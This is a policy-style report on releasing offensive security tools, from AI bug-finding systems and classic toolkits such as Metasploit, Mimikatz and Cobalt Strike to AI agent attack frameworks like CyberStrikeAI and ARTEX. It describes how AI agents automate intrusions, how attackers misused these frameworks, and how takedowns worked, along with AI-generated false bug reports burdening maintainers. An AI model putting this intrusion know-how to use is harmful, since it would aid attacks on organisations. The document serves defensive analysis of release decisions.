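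### What removed the barrier

Chin and colleagues then built OSS-CRS, a framework that runs these systems on an ordinary machine. A user picks a target and fills in one configuration file. Each system gets its own containers, a separate network, fixed processor cores and a memory cap. In the standard set-up, all its requests to AI models go through a proxy program that adds up the cost and blocks further requests when the budget runs out. Without such a limit, a system can spend over $1,000 an hour.

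The repackaged ATLANTIS found ten flaws, three of high severity, in eight projects. It searched each project for up to 24 hours. The port lost little of the original's ability, because the team barely changed the main bug-finding code and left out one component that had contributed only 1.7% of ATLANTIS's results in the competition.

Several of the researchers had built ATLANTIS, so outsiders would probably need longer than their eight person-days. Coding agents can now do some of this work, though, and FuzzingBrain's team used AI to write over 90% of its code.

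In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, accepted OSS-CRS as a project. By then Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. Woeste reports that maintainers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more.

The foundation also hosts FuzzingBrain. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system found 28 vulnerabilities in the competition, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that found 36 of the 40 planted C flaws from the final. This test was easier than the competition because the developers had newer models and already knew the challenges.

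The new version reports a vulnerability only if it can reproduce the crash, so maintainers don't receive reports of flaws that don't exist. The team has reported 62 vulnerabilities since the prize money ran out. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36, which is a good record.

### Hostile use

Chin et al. and Zhang et al. both acknowledge that attackers could use these systems, but neither paper describes a case of it. Both groups include people who built the systems, and neither set out to investigate misuse. As with fuzzers, the absence of documented cases is weak evidence that attackers haven't used them.

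Both papers argue that the release favours defenders because the systems write patches as well as proofs of vulnerability. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker can ignore the patches, and a patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept it and users update.

The timing of the release could also have helped attackers. Four teams published their systems while the real flaws from the final were still being disclosed privately. Anyone who got one of those systems running on the same projects might have found the same flaws before the maintainers fixed them. Woeste describes a similar but harmless case, in which some projects fixed bugs before receiving the reports, probably because the teams had already given them the fuzz targets, which found the same bugs again. A team should therefore wait to release a bug finder until maintainers have fixed the flaws it found, or at least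 had a fair chance to.

These systems are also an awkward choice for many attackers. They generally need the target's source code and a working fuzz target, and they stop at a crash. The agentic attack frameworks that appeared around the same time go on to plan and carry out an intrusion.

### The burden on maintainers

The best-documented harm comes from reports of flaws that AI models invented, like those that ended curl's bug bounty. It involves no malice, and most of it did not come from the DARPA systems. Stenberg tried banning the senders, but they could return under new accounts. He also tried shaming them publicly, which helped only somewhat, according to LWN. Requiring a proof would have caught many of those reports, because it is easy to check whether a claimed crash happens.

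Better reports then created a harder problem. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that curl has received hundreds of reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI. They are usually accurate. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he writes that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that the reports are easy to generate but rarely contain fixes.

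The curl project has had to change how it handles vulnerability reports. It refused all of them in July 2026 (Feedbagel, *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*). In October it received about ten a day, and Stenberg announced in his weekly letter of 24 October 2026 that curl would handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public from then on. This saves the maintainers work, but attackers can now read about those flaws before the fix is released.

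Even a well-run scanner adds to maintainers' work. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service that curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, with files to reproduce them and, in many cases, patches. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was completely wrong, since its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it reported. Stenberg still considers the reports high quality, but at two hours each, they would take one person more than two working weeks.

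Other projects have the same trouble. Chin and colleagues mention that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, criticised Google for reporting real bugs without supplying patches. A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI contributions affect large projects most and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

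Attaching a patch to a bug report helps only if the patch is correct. In the final, 84% of the patches from ATLANTIS were accurate, but only 23% of those from FuzzingBrain were. Someone has to check them, preferably the sender. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

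### Packaging as a release decision

Mechanical Phish and ATLANTIS were both public but very hard to install. ATLANTIS became practical for outsiders to run once somebody had packaged it. A team about to publish a framework can therefore decide separately whether to put the code online and whether to make it easy to run. It can publish the code so that other researchers can check the results, and leave out the installer until it has seen how people use the framework.

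Packaging is also the best time to add safeguards, because most users keep the default settings. OSS-CRS and Buttercup both let users limit spending. OSS-CRS also provides isolation, though its developers designed this mainly to let several systems share a machine. These features protect the person running the tool, but they don't stop that person from forwarding every result to a maintainer unread.

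A package could do more for maintainers by refusing to produce a report without a proof, comparing each finding with what the project counts as a vulnerability, and asking the user to confirm having read the patch. Woeste recommends the comparison after the experience with Apache POI. A determined user could remove all three checks from open code, but the checks would still reduce careless reports.

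If a framework's developers leave the packaging to others, those people choose the default settings. When a framework is useful enough that outsiders will package it anyway, its developers should probably package it first, with the safeguards switched on.

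## Attack toolkits run by people: the longest record of misuse

An attack toolkit is published software for breaking into systems, made for authorised testing and operated by a person. Attackers can run a fuzzer entirely on their own computers, but a toolkit has to run on the victim's machines or connect to them, so investigators often recover parts of it. The evidence of misuse is therefore much better for toolkits than for fuzzers or cyber reasoning systems, and it goes back about thirty years.

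### SATAN: finding weaknesses without using them

The argument over publishing such tools intensified in 1995, when Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. It checked networks for about a dozen well-known weaknesses, such as shared folders open to anyone, and explained how to fix each one.

SATAN's developers tried to prevent misuse mainly by leaving intrusive features out of the release. According to *What SATAN Is* (1995), SATAN reported problems without exploiting them. Its developers also had more intrusive tools, but "giving them away to the world at large is not the goal".

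Critics still objected. *Call Me Irresponsible* (Erickson, 1995) quotes the head of the US defence department's computer-security team, who compared the release to handing a gun to a 12-year-old. Farmer expected "some serious damage to some people" but thought the release would make administrators more careful. His employer, Silicon Graphics, objected just before the release. Farmer left rather than accept the alternatives he recalls in *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), which were to give SATAN only to the company's customers, turn it into a company product, or drop it.

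Restricting the tool to customers would not have kept it from every intruder. Erickson mentions that Kevin Mitnick, the best-known hacker of the time, had already broken into Farmer's system and taken an early version.

The CERT Coordination Center (1995), which helps organisations respond to security incidents, received a copy of SATAN before its release and published a list of the weaknesses it looked for, with fixes. CERT also expected misuse, because an easy tool for finding these old weaknesses raised the threat to anyone who had not fixed them. It warned that even well-meaning users could scan other people's networks by accident, because SATAN could follow connections to machines the user had not chosen to test.

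Neither the predicted disaster nor the hoped-for clean-up happened. In late 1996 Farmer used SATAN to survey more than 2,200 websites without asking their owners. Garfinkel (1996), in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*, reports that 31% were highly vulnerable and another 34% somewhat vulnerable. There was no matching survey from before the release, so SATAN may have helped a little. But about two thirds of these sites still had known weaknesses, despite the free tool, heavy publicity and a list of fixes.

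### Metasploit: exploits that work

Metasploit includes exploits, which SATAN left out. HD Moore was a penetration tester, paid by companies to try to break into their systems, and he found most published exploits useless for professional work. They often worked on only one version of a program and came without the information needed to adapt them. *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) describes how he built a common framework and released it in October 2003 with 11 exploits. The next version, six months later, had 19, all rewritten and most of them much improved. The framework saved both testers and attackers a lot of work.

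Moore did not restrict who could use it. In Roberts's *The mind of HD Moore*, he argues that anyone who gives security information to some people has to give it to everybody. He cites a case in which CERT let some customers buy information about vulnerabilities early, and somebody used it to write an exploit. He concludes that "Partial disclosure never works", which is too strong. One leak shows that restricting access can fail, but even a leaky restriction may give most defenders some extra time.

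Metasploit's developers changed its licence twice, but neither change was aimed at attackers. They tightened it after a company sold a product based on their code and gave nothing back, then loosened it in 2008 to attract contributors.

The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009. In *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), Moore told Rapid7 that the project had about 33,000 users at the time of the sale and, a year or two later, 200,000 to 300,000 a month. The code was already free, so most of this growth probably came from better maintenance and more publicity.

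The Daily Swig (2020) reported that Turla, an espionage group linked to the Russian state, had been using Metasploit for two years to get its first foothold in a network. Turla could write its own tools, but Metasploit helped hide its identity, because defenders who caught the intrusion early found only a program that many others use. An estimate of marginal risk can easily miss this benefit by assuming that a published tool adds nothing for a group that could have built one itself.

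### Mimikatz: published to force a repair

Mimikatz extracts passwords from the memory of a Windows computer. An intruder who controls one machine can use those passwords to log in to others on the same network. Its developer, Benjamin Delpy, reported the underlying weakness to Microsoft in 2011, but the company dismissed his report, according to CIO's *What is Mimikatz?*. He released the tool to prove that the problem was real.

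A stranger at a conference in Moscow demanded a copy of Delpy's source code on a USB drive. SecurityWeek reports that Delpy handed it over and then immediately published the code so that defenders could study what criminals were likely to use against them. That was a reasonable decision, since the person who had threatened him already had the code and secrecy would only have kept it from everyone else.

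Publication probably sped up the repair. In 2013 Microsoft let users switch off the feature that Mimikatz exploited, and Windows 10 has it off by default. However, CIO points out that an intruder with administrator rights can switch it on again, and that many organisations kept older versions of Windows.

Mimikatz contributed to much greater harm than any recorded for SATAN. It was a main component of NotPetya, the destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017. Microsoft counted more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries. NotPetya also used exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, so Mimikatz accounts for only part of the damage. CISA's *Publicly Available Tools Seen in Cyber Incidents Worldwide*, a joint report by the cyber security authorities of five countries, lists Mimikatz among five public tools that attackers were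 using around the world. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, was still adding reports to its *MimiKatz* page in October 2026.

### Cobalt Strike: sold to approved buyers

Cobalt Strike, developed in 2012, lets a tester imitate a skilled intruder. The tester plants a small program on a target's computer and controls it from a remote command server. Unlike the other three tools, it was a commercial product, and its owner checked customers before selling to them.

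Criminals obtained Cobalt Strike despite the seller's checks on buyers. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, explains that they buy licences for such tools, steal them, or crack trial versions. The checks also kept out some defenders. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) quotes a complaint that the previous owner had restricted security companies from buying the product, which they needed to learn how to detect it.

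TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that in 2020 the security company Recorded Future identified more than 10,000 command servers used by malicious software. According to Cyware's *Top Penetration Testing Toolkits Abused by Cybercriminals*, Cobalt Strike, whose seller checks buyers, accounted for 13.5% of these servers, and Metasploit, which is free, for 10.5%. Checking buyers doesn't contain a program once a working copy is in circulation, though there might have been more Cobalt Strike servers without the checks.

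One group used cracked copies in its 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. It took over more than 80% of the IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Microsoft reported that attackers had used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices within two years.

### Litvak's map of who reuses published tools

The best systematic evidence of its time comes from *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020), in which Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, set out to replace opinions about published tools with data. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) puts the number of tools at 129. The Daily Swig reports that he traced 80 by their code and 29 more through other companies' reports, a total of 109, so one of the accounts is probably wrong.

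Malware developers often copy a published library into their own program and remove any text that would identify it, but the copied instructions are harder to disguise. Because every compiler produces slightly different machine code, Litvak compiled each library in many ways and extracted patterns to use as fingerprints. He then searched for these fingerprints in a database of millions of malware samples and matched the results against thousands of samples that security companies had attributed to particular groups.

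| Kind of tool | Use to an intruder | What Litvak found |
|---|---|---|
| Memory injection libraries | Run a program without saving it as a file | Among the most reused, led by ReflectiveDllInjection and MemoryModule |
| Remote access tools | Control a victim's computer from elsewhere | Among the most reused, led by Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar |
| Lateral movement tools | Spread from one computer to others | Mimikatz dominated |
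| Tools that bypass Windows permission prompts | Gain administrator rights unnoticed | UACME dominated, though Asian groups seemed to prefer Win7Elevate |
| Credential-stealing tools | Collect passwords | Little used |

Litvak thought attackers ignored the published credential stealers because criminal forums offered better ones. He counted Mimikatz, which also steals credentials, under lateral movement. Publishing the tools he classed as credential stealers seems to have helped attackers little. Attackers also rarely used tools that took real understanding to operate, even obviously powerful ones.

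Attackers of every skill level reused published code. The least skilled pasted it in with little idea of how it worked. Ordinary cybercriminals could usually adapt it, and the most capable groups, many of them state-sponsored, built it into their own tools. Litvak's *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (2020) describes one library found in the malware of five groups, including North Korea's Lazarus and the criminal operation TrickBot. It also finds that reports about attackers had mentioned published tools increasingly often since 2015, though better reporting could partly explain the increase.

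The method has some large blind spots:

- It covers only malware that somebody caught and added to the database. Successful secret operations are missing.
- Attackers can rewrite a tool, or copy only its idea, without leaving a matching pattern.
- For script-based tools, Litvak relied on what other companies had chosen to report.
- He picked well-known projects, so the results say little about the thousands of obscure ones.
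- A match shows that a group used the code but not how many people it harmed, or what the group would have done if nobody had published it.

No later study seems to have repeated the count. Hilt and Zahravi of the security company Trend Micro used AI to sort through GitHub projects and identify early the ones that attackers might adopt. They give examples, such as APT41, a state-linked group that used a published tool to send its commands through Google Sheets. But their summary does not include a count of how many groups adopted each tool.

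### Does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

Critics of publication argue that it gives attackers tools they would otherwise have to buy or develop. This seems right but incomplete. Litvak found that weak groups use published tools to fill gaps in their abilities, while strong groups use them to free their developers for other work.

Supporters say that defenders need the same tools to test their systems, train new staff and learn to recognise attacks. There is some evidence for this. Litvak's fingerprints identify attackers' tools by their copied code, and in June 2020 Intezer used one to find Lazarus tools that almost no antivirus program had detected. But defenders would have needed the fingerprint less if the library had never been public. Litvak told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits was still lacking, and he doubted that complete remote-control tools were worth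 publishing.

Neither side can settle this by counting attacks that involve published code. Suppose researchers find one flaw in a popular web browser and another in an obscure accounting program. People who publish exploits will mostly choose the browser, and so will criminals. The browser flaw will then have both a published exploit and many attacks, even if no criminal ever looked at the exploit.

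One way around this problem is to compare each flaw with itself over time. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. A flaw's appeal does not change that much overnight, so publicity must have mattered a great deal. But the study can't isolate the effect of exploit code, because technical descriptions and patches often come out around the same time, and attackers can learn from those too.

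Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, used a method from medicine to compare flaws that attackers had used with similar flaws that they hadn't. A published exploit was a significantly better warning sign of attack than a high official severity score, which did no better than choosing flaws at random. The best sign was an exploit for sale on the black market. Matching similar flaws makes the comparison fairer, but a published exploit could still reflect attackers' interest rather than cause it.

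The most useful result for a release decision is from Mitra and Ransbotham (2015). *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared vulnerabilities that were made public immediately with those first disclosed to a limited group. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets, but it did not change the total number of attacks. On this evidence, publication mainly gives attackers an earlier start. That is still harmful because defenders need time to install patches, which is a good reason to give them advance notice, as SATAN's developers did through CERT.

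All three studies are about individual vulnerabilities. A toolkit such as Mimikatz stays useful for many years and works regardless of which flaw let the intruder in, so its effect on the total number of attacks could be larger.

### The campaign against illegal Cobalt Strike copies

Cobalt Strike is the best example of partly containing a tool after cracked copies have spread. In 2022 Google published detection rules that recognise older versions of the program. Cracked copies are usually at least one version behind, so defenders could block them with little disruption to paying customers who kept up to date.

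Fortra then joined Microsoft and Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among health companies. On 31 March 2023 they obtained an order from a federal court in New York. According to Vumetric's *Microsoft and Fortra crack down on malicious Cobalt Strike servers* (2023), the order let them seize domain names and take down servers that hosted cracked versions of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes this as a change of approach for the company, which had previously targeted the servers of one malware family at a time.

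Police forces joined in the following year. In the last week of June 2024, an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86%) were offline. The police took down some servers themselves and notified the providers hosting others.

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% over two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. ITPro reports that the figure refers to copies observed daily, and that Fortra had seized more than 200 domains. Illegal servers also stayed online for less time after detection, under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Fortra told Cybersecurity Dive that this was largely because the partners now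 identified servers and notified providers automatically.

The 80% fall is Fortra's own count, and Fortra has an interest in the result. It doesn't show that attacks fell by anything close to 80%, because some criminals may have hidden their servers better and others may have switched to a different toolkit. A server that stays up for several days can also be enough for a ransomware attack. The cracked files still exist, so the partners have to keep searching for new servers.

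Even this much would have been nearly impossible with Mimikatz. Anyone may legally copy Mimikatz or Metasploit, but Fortra owns Cobalt Strike, so it could go to court over the copying itself, and it had a commercial reason to pay for years of enforcement. Cobalt Strike also puts a number linked to the customer's licence into the programs it generates. Criminals can change that number, but a missing number, or one that turns up in many unrelated attacks, helps investigators spot a cracked copy. Cobalt Strike also needs a command server, which investigators can find by scanning the internet, while Mimikatz runs on the victim's machine without one.

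Litvak suggested that developers of free tools could at least copy the identifying marks, by putting unusual values into their code. Mimikatz already has such a mark, whether or not it was intended. It can forge login tickets for a Windows network, and by default they last ten years, which no normal ticket does. Many attackers are not careful enough to change this setting. The developers of a self-improving agent framework could add similar marks with very little effort. Reproducing the rest of the Cobalt Strike campaign would be much harder, because copies of an openly licensed framework are legal, and a copy that runs an open-weight model on the user's own computer may have no server to take down.

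## AI attack frameworks of 2025 and 2026: adoption, misuse and withdrawal

An agentic attack framework is published software in which AI agents plan and carry out the steps of an intrusion. Developers make these frameworks for authorised testing, as Moore made Metasploit, but attackers have started using some within months of their release. The owners of two, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, then tried to withdraw them. These are the closest precedents for a team that wants to withdraw its self-improving framework after finding that people are misusing it.

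### What a framework adds to a toolkit

A tester using a toolkit such as Metasploit chooses an exploit, runs it, reads the result and decides what to try next. In an agentic framework, a language model makes those choices. Suppose a company hires someone to test the 300 machines in its offices. With a toolkit, the tester has to read a long scan report, notice that one printer still has its factory password, and work out why that matters. A framework passes the report to a model, which can spot the printer, pick the next tool and keep working overnight unattended.

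These frameworks mostly use familiar tools. CyberStrikeAI's developer describes it as a platform that integrates more than 100 security tools and has a program to coordinate them. The framework replaces skilled labour. Attackers in Litvak's study neglected tools that were hard to master, and a model could now make those tools usable.

Like the *Darwin Gödel Machine* release, ARTEX comes without a model. According to Cox's *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026), users connect it to one from Anthropic, DeepSeek or another provider.

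### Early alarms: HexStrike AI and Villager

HexStrike AI, which lets a language model operate about 150 existing security tools, caused the first big alarm. In late August 2025, Citrix disclosed several flaws in NetScaler, equipment many companies use to give staff remote access. Within days, Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing using HexStrike AI to exploit the flaws. Some claimed to have succeeded, and some offered vulnerable devices for sale.

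The forum posts are good evidence that criminals were interested in HexStrike AI almost immediately, but weak evidence that they used it successfully. Check Point had seen the posts but did not identify a victim of an attack with the tool. Criminals who are selling something have a reason to exaggerate. Attackers had also exploited one of the flaws before Citrix announced it, so a NetScaler break-in that week need not have involved an AI tool.

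Villager, from a Chinese group called Cyberspike, caused similar concern that September. The security company Straiker reported about 10,000 downloads in two months, but the number of users was probably much smaller because download counts include automated copying and repeat installations. Straiker did not report any attacks using Villager, but warned that criminals might adopt it as they had adopted Cobalt Strike.

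### CyberStrikeAI: from first commit to discontinuation

CyberStrikeAI is much better documented. Its developer, who uses the name Ed1s0nZ, added the first code to the public repository on 8 November 2025. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, reports in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that few machines were running the tool around that date. Between 20 January and 26 February 2026, it observed 21 IP addresses running the tool, 16 of them in China, Singapore and Hong Kong.

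One of the 21 addresses linked the tool to real attacks. Amazon had published that address in a report on an attacker who used AI to help break into Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. Team Cymru found that the machine at that address identified itself as running CyberStrikeAI, and traffic records showed it communicating with FortiGate devices. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI, though they may have used other tools on the same machine for some or all of the break-ins.

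Team Cymru also concludes that the developer, Ed1s0nZ, has some ties to the Chinese government. Ed1s0nZ shared the tool with a project run by Knownsec, a company that reportedly works for Chinese state agencies. The developer's profile also listed an award from a vulnerability database overseen by the state, though the mention later disappeared. A security researcher in China could easily do both without working for the state, so these links are better evidence that state groups knew about the tool than grounds for suspecting the developer.

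CyberStrikeAI became popular over the following months. On 10 October, the project had about 7,400 stars (users' bookmarks) and 1,300 forks, according to a saved copy of its repository page linked in The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The Chinese security company ThreatBook had bought the project in late September.

The attacks continued after the sale. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. Researchers at the security company TrendAI found target lists, logs and results on it, mostly from a short period in October. CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents and could generate fake login pages in Japanese.

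The server held reports on at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI describes "validation activity" against them, meaning that the platform had checked them for usable weaknesses, but not necessarily that it had broken into all 19. Each report had the same format and came with an index of evidence, as a client would expect from an honest tester. CyberStrikeAI's developers advertised human oversight and an auditable record of each test, and the attacker benefited from the record-keeping too.

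In November the security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI after getting in and went on to take control of entire networks.

At the end of November, ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version because of the abuse. It said it had permanently removed the project from GitHub and similar sites, and warned users that any forks might be unsafe. The Hacker News found independent forks still online.

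The warning about forks was sensible, since someone had already circulated a backdoored copy of ARTEX. Honest testers who still want a tool after it is withdrawn have to get it from unofficial sources.

CyberStrikeAI's stated safeguard against misuse was a notice that people should use it only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. The notice made the rule clear to honest users and may have given the developer some legal protection, but, like a licence clause, it did little to stop attackers.

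### ARTEX: removal and spread

ARTEX is newer than CyberStrikeAI and has spread much further. Its developer, who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27, removed it from GitHub on 8 October 2026. By then, security companies had linked it to intrusions by groups that appeared to be working in the interests of a state. In a statement on GitHub, Autumn-27 denied any association with the attacks, called them "entirely counter to my original intent", and planned to make ARTEX closed-source and stop updating it.

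An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. Cox spoke to several people who were distributing copies in November. *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026), a newsletter from the same day, takes its title from a refusal to delete a copy.

The attacks also continued, and in November the FBI warned that hackers using ARTEX had targeted organisations around the world in government, healthcare, telecommunications, law, defence, finance and semiconductors. It said ARTEX could complete an intrusion, from studying the target to stealing its data, within a few hours. The users seem to include both Chinese spies and criminals who want money.

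The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (4 December 2026) gives the most detailed count of ARTEX installations. It draws on research by Intezer, where Litvak did his study of published tools. Intezer sells security products, so it gains from alarm about ARTEX, but its method is simple enough for others to repeat.

An ARTEX user controls the agents through a web console that runs on the user's own server. Every version of ARTEX, including the translation and forks that have changed the name, displays the same small icon in the browser tab. The researchers searched for that icon in records from Validin, a company that regularly scans the public internet. Between 1 June and 24 November 2026, they found 8,427 addresses with an ARTEX console, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal.

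Fewer than 10 new consoles appeared each week in August. After 8 October, between 900 and 1,300 appeared each week, for a total of 7,596 in almost seven weeks. About 4,200 were online during the last week of the data.

Litvak's search of malware samples would have missed nearly all of this, because ARTEX runs on the attacker's server and leaves no copy on the victim's systems. Its console is easy to find only because so many users leave it open to the internet.

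### What the official warnings establish

The Canadian government issued a warning on 21 November, followed by the Italian government on 23 November and the Swiss government on 24 November, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own*. Britain's cybersecurity agency had reported a rise in attacks with autonomous tools since September.

The Italian warning came from CSIRT Italia, the national team that responds to security incidents. It describes groups of agents that worked in parallel and compromised large numbers of systems within hours. The agents looked for configuration mistakes, combined minor flaws into serious attacks, and wrote new malicious code during the attack to get past defences. CSIRT Italia believes such agents let even loosely organised attackers achieve results that used to require skilled people.

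The Italian and Swiss agencies named ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, CAIRN, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness. DeepSeek is an AI company, and its harness appears to be an ordinary agent scaffold rather than an attack tool. Attackers evidently don't need a framework built for breaking into systems, which matters to anyone releasing a general agent framework.

### Why the Swiss success rate changed

The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* on 24 November, shortly after receiving its first reports of such attacks. The attacks affected companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. According to the notice, the attackers had succeeded in every case the agency knew of. The next day, Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) reported this in its headline as a 100% success rate.

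On 26 November the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF figures that differed from those in the notice. He said there were five confirmed cases and that attackers had got in four times. Three of the targets were operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those attacks had succeeded. He reported no major outages. Constantin (2026) notes the discrepancy in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* and says that SRF's report does not explain it.

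The most likely explanation is that the agency learned of a failed attack between the Tuesday and the Thursday. Reports had started to come in only a few days earlier, so one more case could easily change the total. The agency may also have reviewed an existing case and decided that the attackers hadn't got in.

Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reports that by 2 December the attackers had targeted ten institutions in four sectors and succeeded at three. At one university, they took data on about 8,000 users. The apparent success rate had fallen from 100% to 80% and then to 30% in eight days.

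New reports of failed attacks can explain most of that fall, but not the drop in successes from four to three. Schütz may have counted break-ins while the later figure counts institutions, which would be lower if attackers broke into one institution twice. Otherwise, the agency must have reclassified a case.

These percentages cover only attacks that were noticed and reported, so they don't measure how often AI agents succeed. Suppose agents attack 1,000 organisations and break into five. Those five notice and call the authorities, while most of the others see nothing unusual, or only the usual failed logins. The authorities then know of five attacks, all successful. As more organisations look for failed attempts, the recorded success rate falls, even if the agents are as good as before. The first Swiss notice showed that these attacks could succeed in Switzerland, but its "all" referred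 to a handful of victims who had come forward.

### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, gives defensive advice. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, is a wider review of how attackers use AI. Matthews (2026) summarises its main findings in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. Attackers had used CAIRN in intrusions against targets that included the US aerospace sector. Others had used a tool based on PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses, which is less serious than breaking in.

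Google also found an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent. The system analyzed software updates to identify the flaws they fixed, then created attacks on machines that had not installed the updates. It could try these attacks without a person directing each step. Its operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server held data stolen from victims, so at least some attacks had worked, but Google did not disclose how many.

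AI attack tools work fast but leave conspicuous traces, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). A company that monitors its systems closely has a fair chance of catching them if somebody reacts quickly. Exploit_agent seems to have been the attackers' own system rather than a published one. If so, some groups would have automated their attacks even without published frameworks.

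Most of the evidence suggests that attackers use AI to work faster and at greater volume rather than to develop new methods. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues". The NCSC lists easily guessed passwords and known flaws as typical ways in. TrendAI reached the same conclusion in Japan, comparing AI attackers to people who look for unlocked doors and can now try thousands at once. CSIRT Italia describes agents that write new code during an attack, but says they also began with weak passwords and wrong settings.

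TrendAI's other two cases show how much an attacker can do without a framework. In one, a person used a language model to plan and to write tools during a 24-day campaign. The attacker broke into a mapping server that still had its default password, and took land records, passwords and email data during the campaign. In the other, an experienced operator had run at least six campaigns since January and used AI only to help write scripts. Attackers would therefore have done some of the damage from frameworks anyway, but more slowly and to fewer organisations.

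Faster attacks are still a serious problem. The NCSC now advises companies to install critical updates for internet-facing systems within 24 hours. Many organisations can't do that, especially small ones without their own technical staff. Before automation, an obscure organisation could go unpatched for weeks without being attacked, because attackers hadn't reached it yet.

### How to read counts of exposed consoles

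Several organisations have counted AI attack tools on the public internet, and their results look hard to reconcile.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Cymru | Addresses that ran CyberStrikeAI at any time | 20 January to 26 February 2026 | 21 |
| TechRadar | Exposed ARTEX installations | Reported 9 November | Over 1,400 |
| The Hacker News | Addresses that showed an ARTEX console at any time | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |
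| The Hacker News | ARTEX consoles online | Last week of that period | About 4,200 |
| Abdullahi | Exposed AI hacking tools that Shadowserver found | Reported 30 November | About 4,200 |

The last row comes from *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026), which reports a worldwide scan by Shadowserver, a non-profit that monitors internet threats. Its count of about 4,200 is for AI hacking tools in general, so it doesn't seem to confirm the count of 4,200 ARTEX consoles in the row above. The close match is probably a coincidence, though both counts are on the same scale, a few thousand at a time.

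Shadowserver's figure of 4,200 counts exposed consoles, meaning those that a stranger can reach over the internet. It is not a count of attackers, because a console's owner may be a criminal, a professional tester, a student, or a security company that wants to see how the tool works. The Hacker News acknowledges that many of the ARTEX consoles belong to researchers and testers.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of 1,400 installations ran alongside other malicious tools. This is a rough indication of how many were suspicious, not an estimate of how many were hostile, because professional testers also keep several attack tools on one server and a criminal may use a separate server for each.

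Some consoles may be honeypots, which are decoy systems that researchers set up to record what attackers do to them. Anyone who wants to see who is looking for ARTEX servers can put up an imitation with the right icon, and a scanner that relies on the icon will count it. Researchers' interest rises after every news report, so the number of decoys and test installations probably rises too.

Users also change addresses. Someone who rents a new server every week for six weeks adds six to a cumulative count but only one to a count on a single day. Team Cymru last saw ten of its 21 CyberStrikeAI addresses before 23 February, so it saw only 11 from that date on. The median ARTEX console stayed reachable for eight days.

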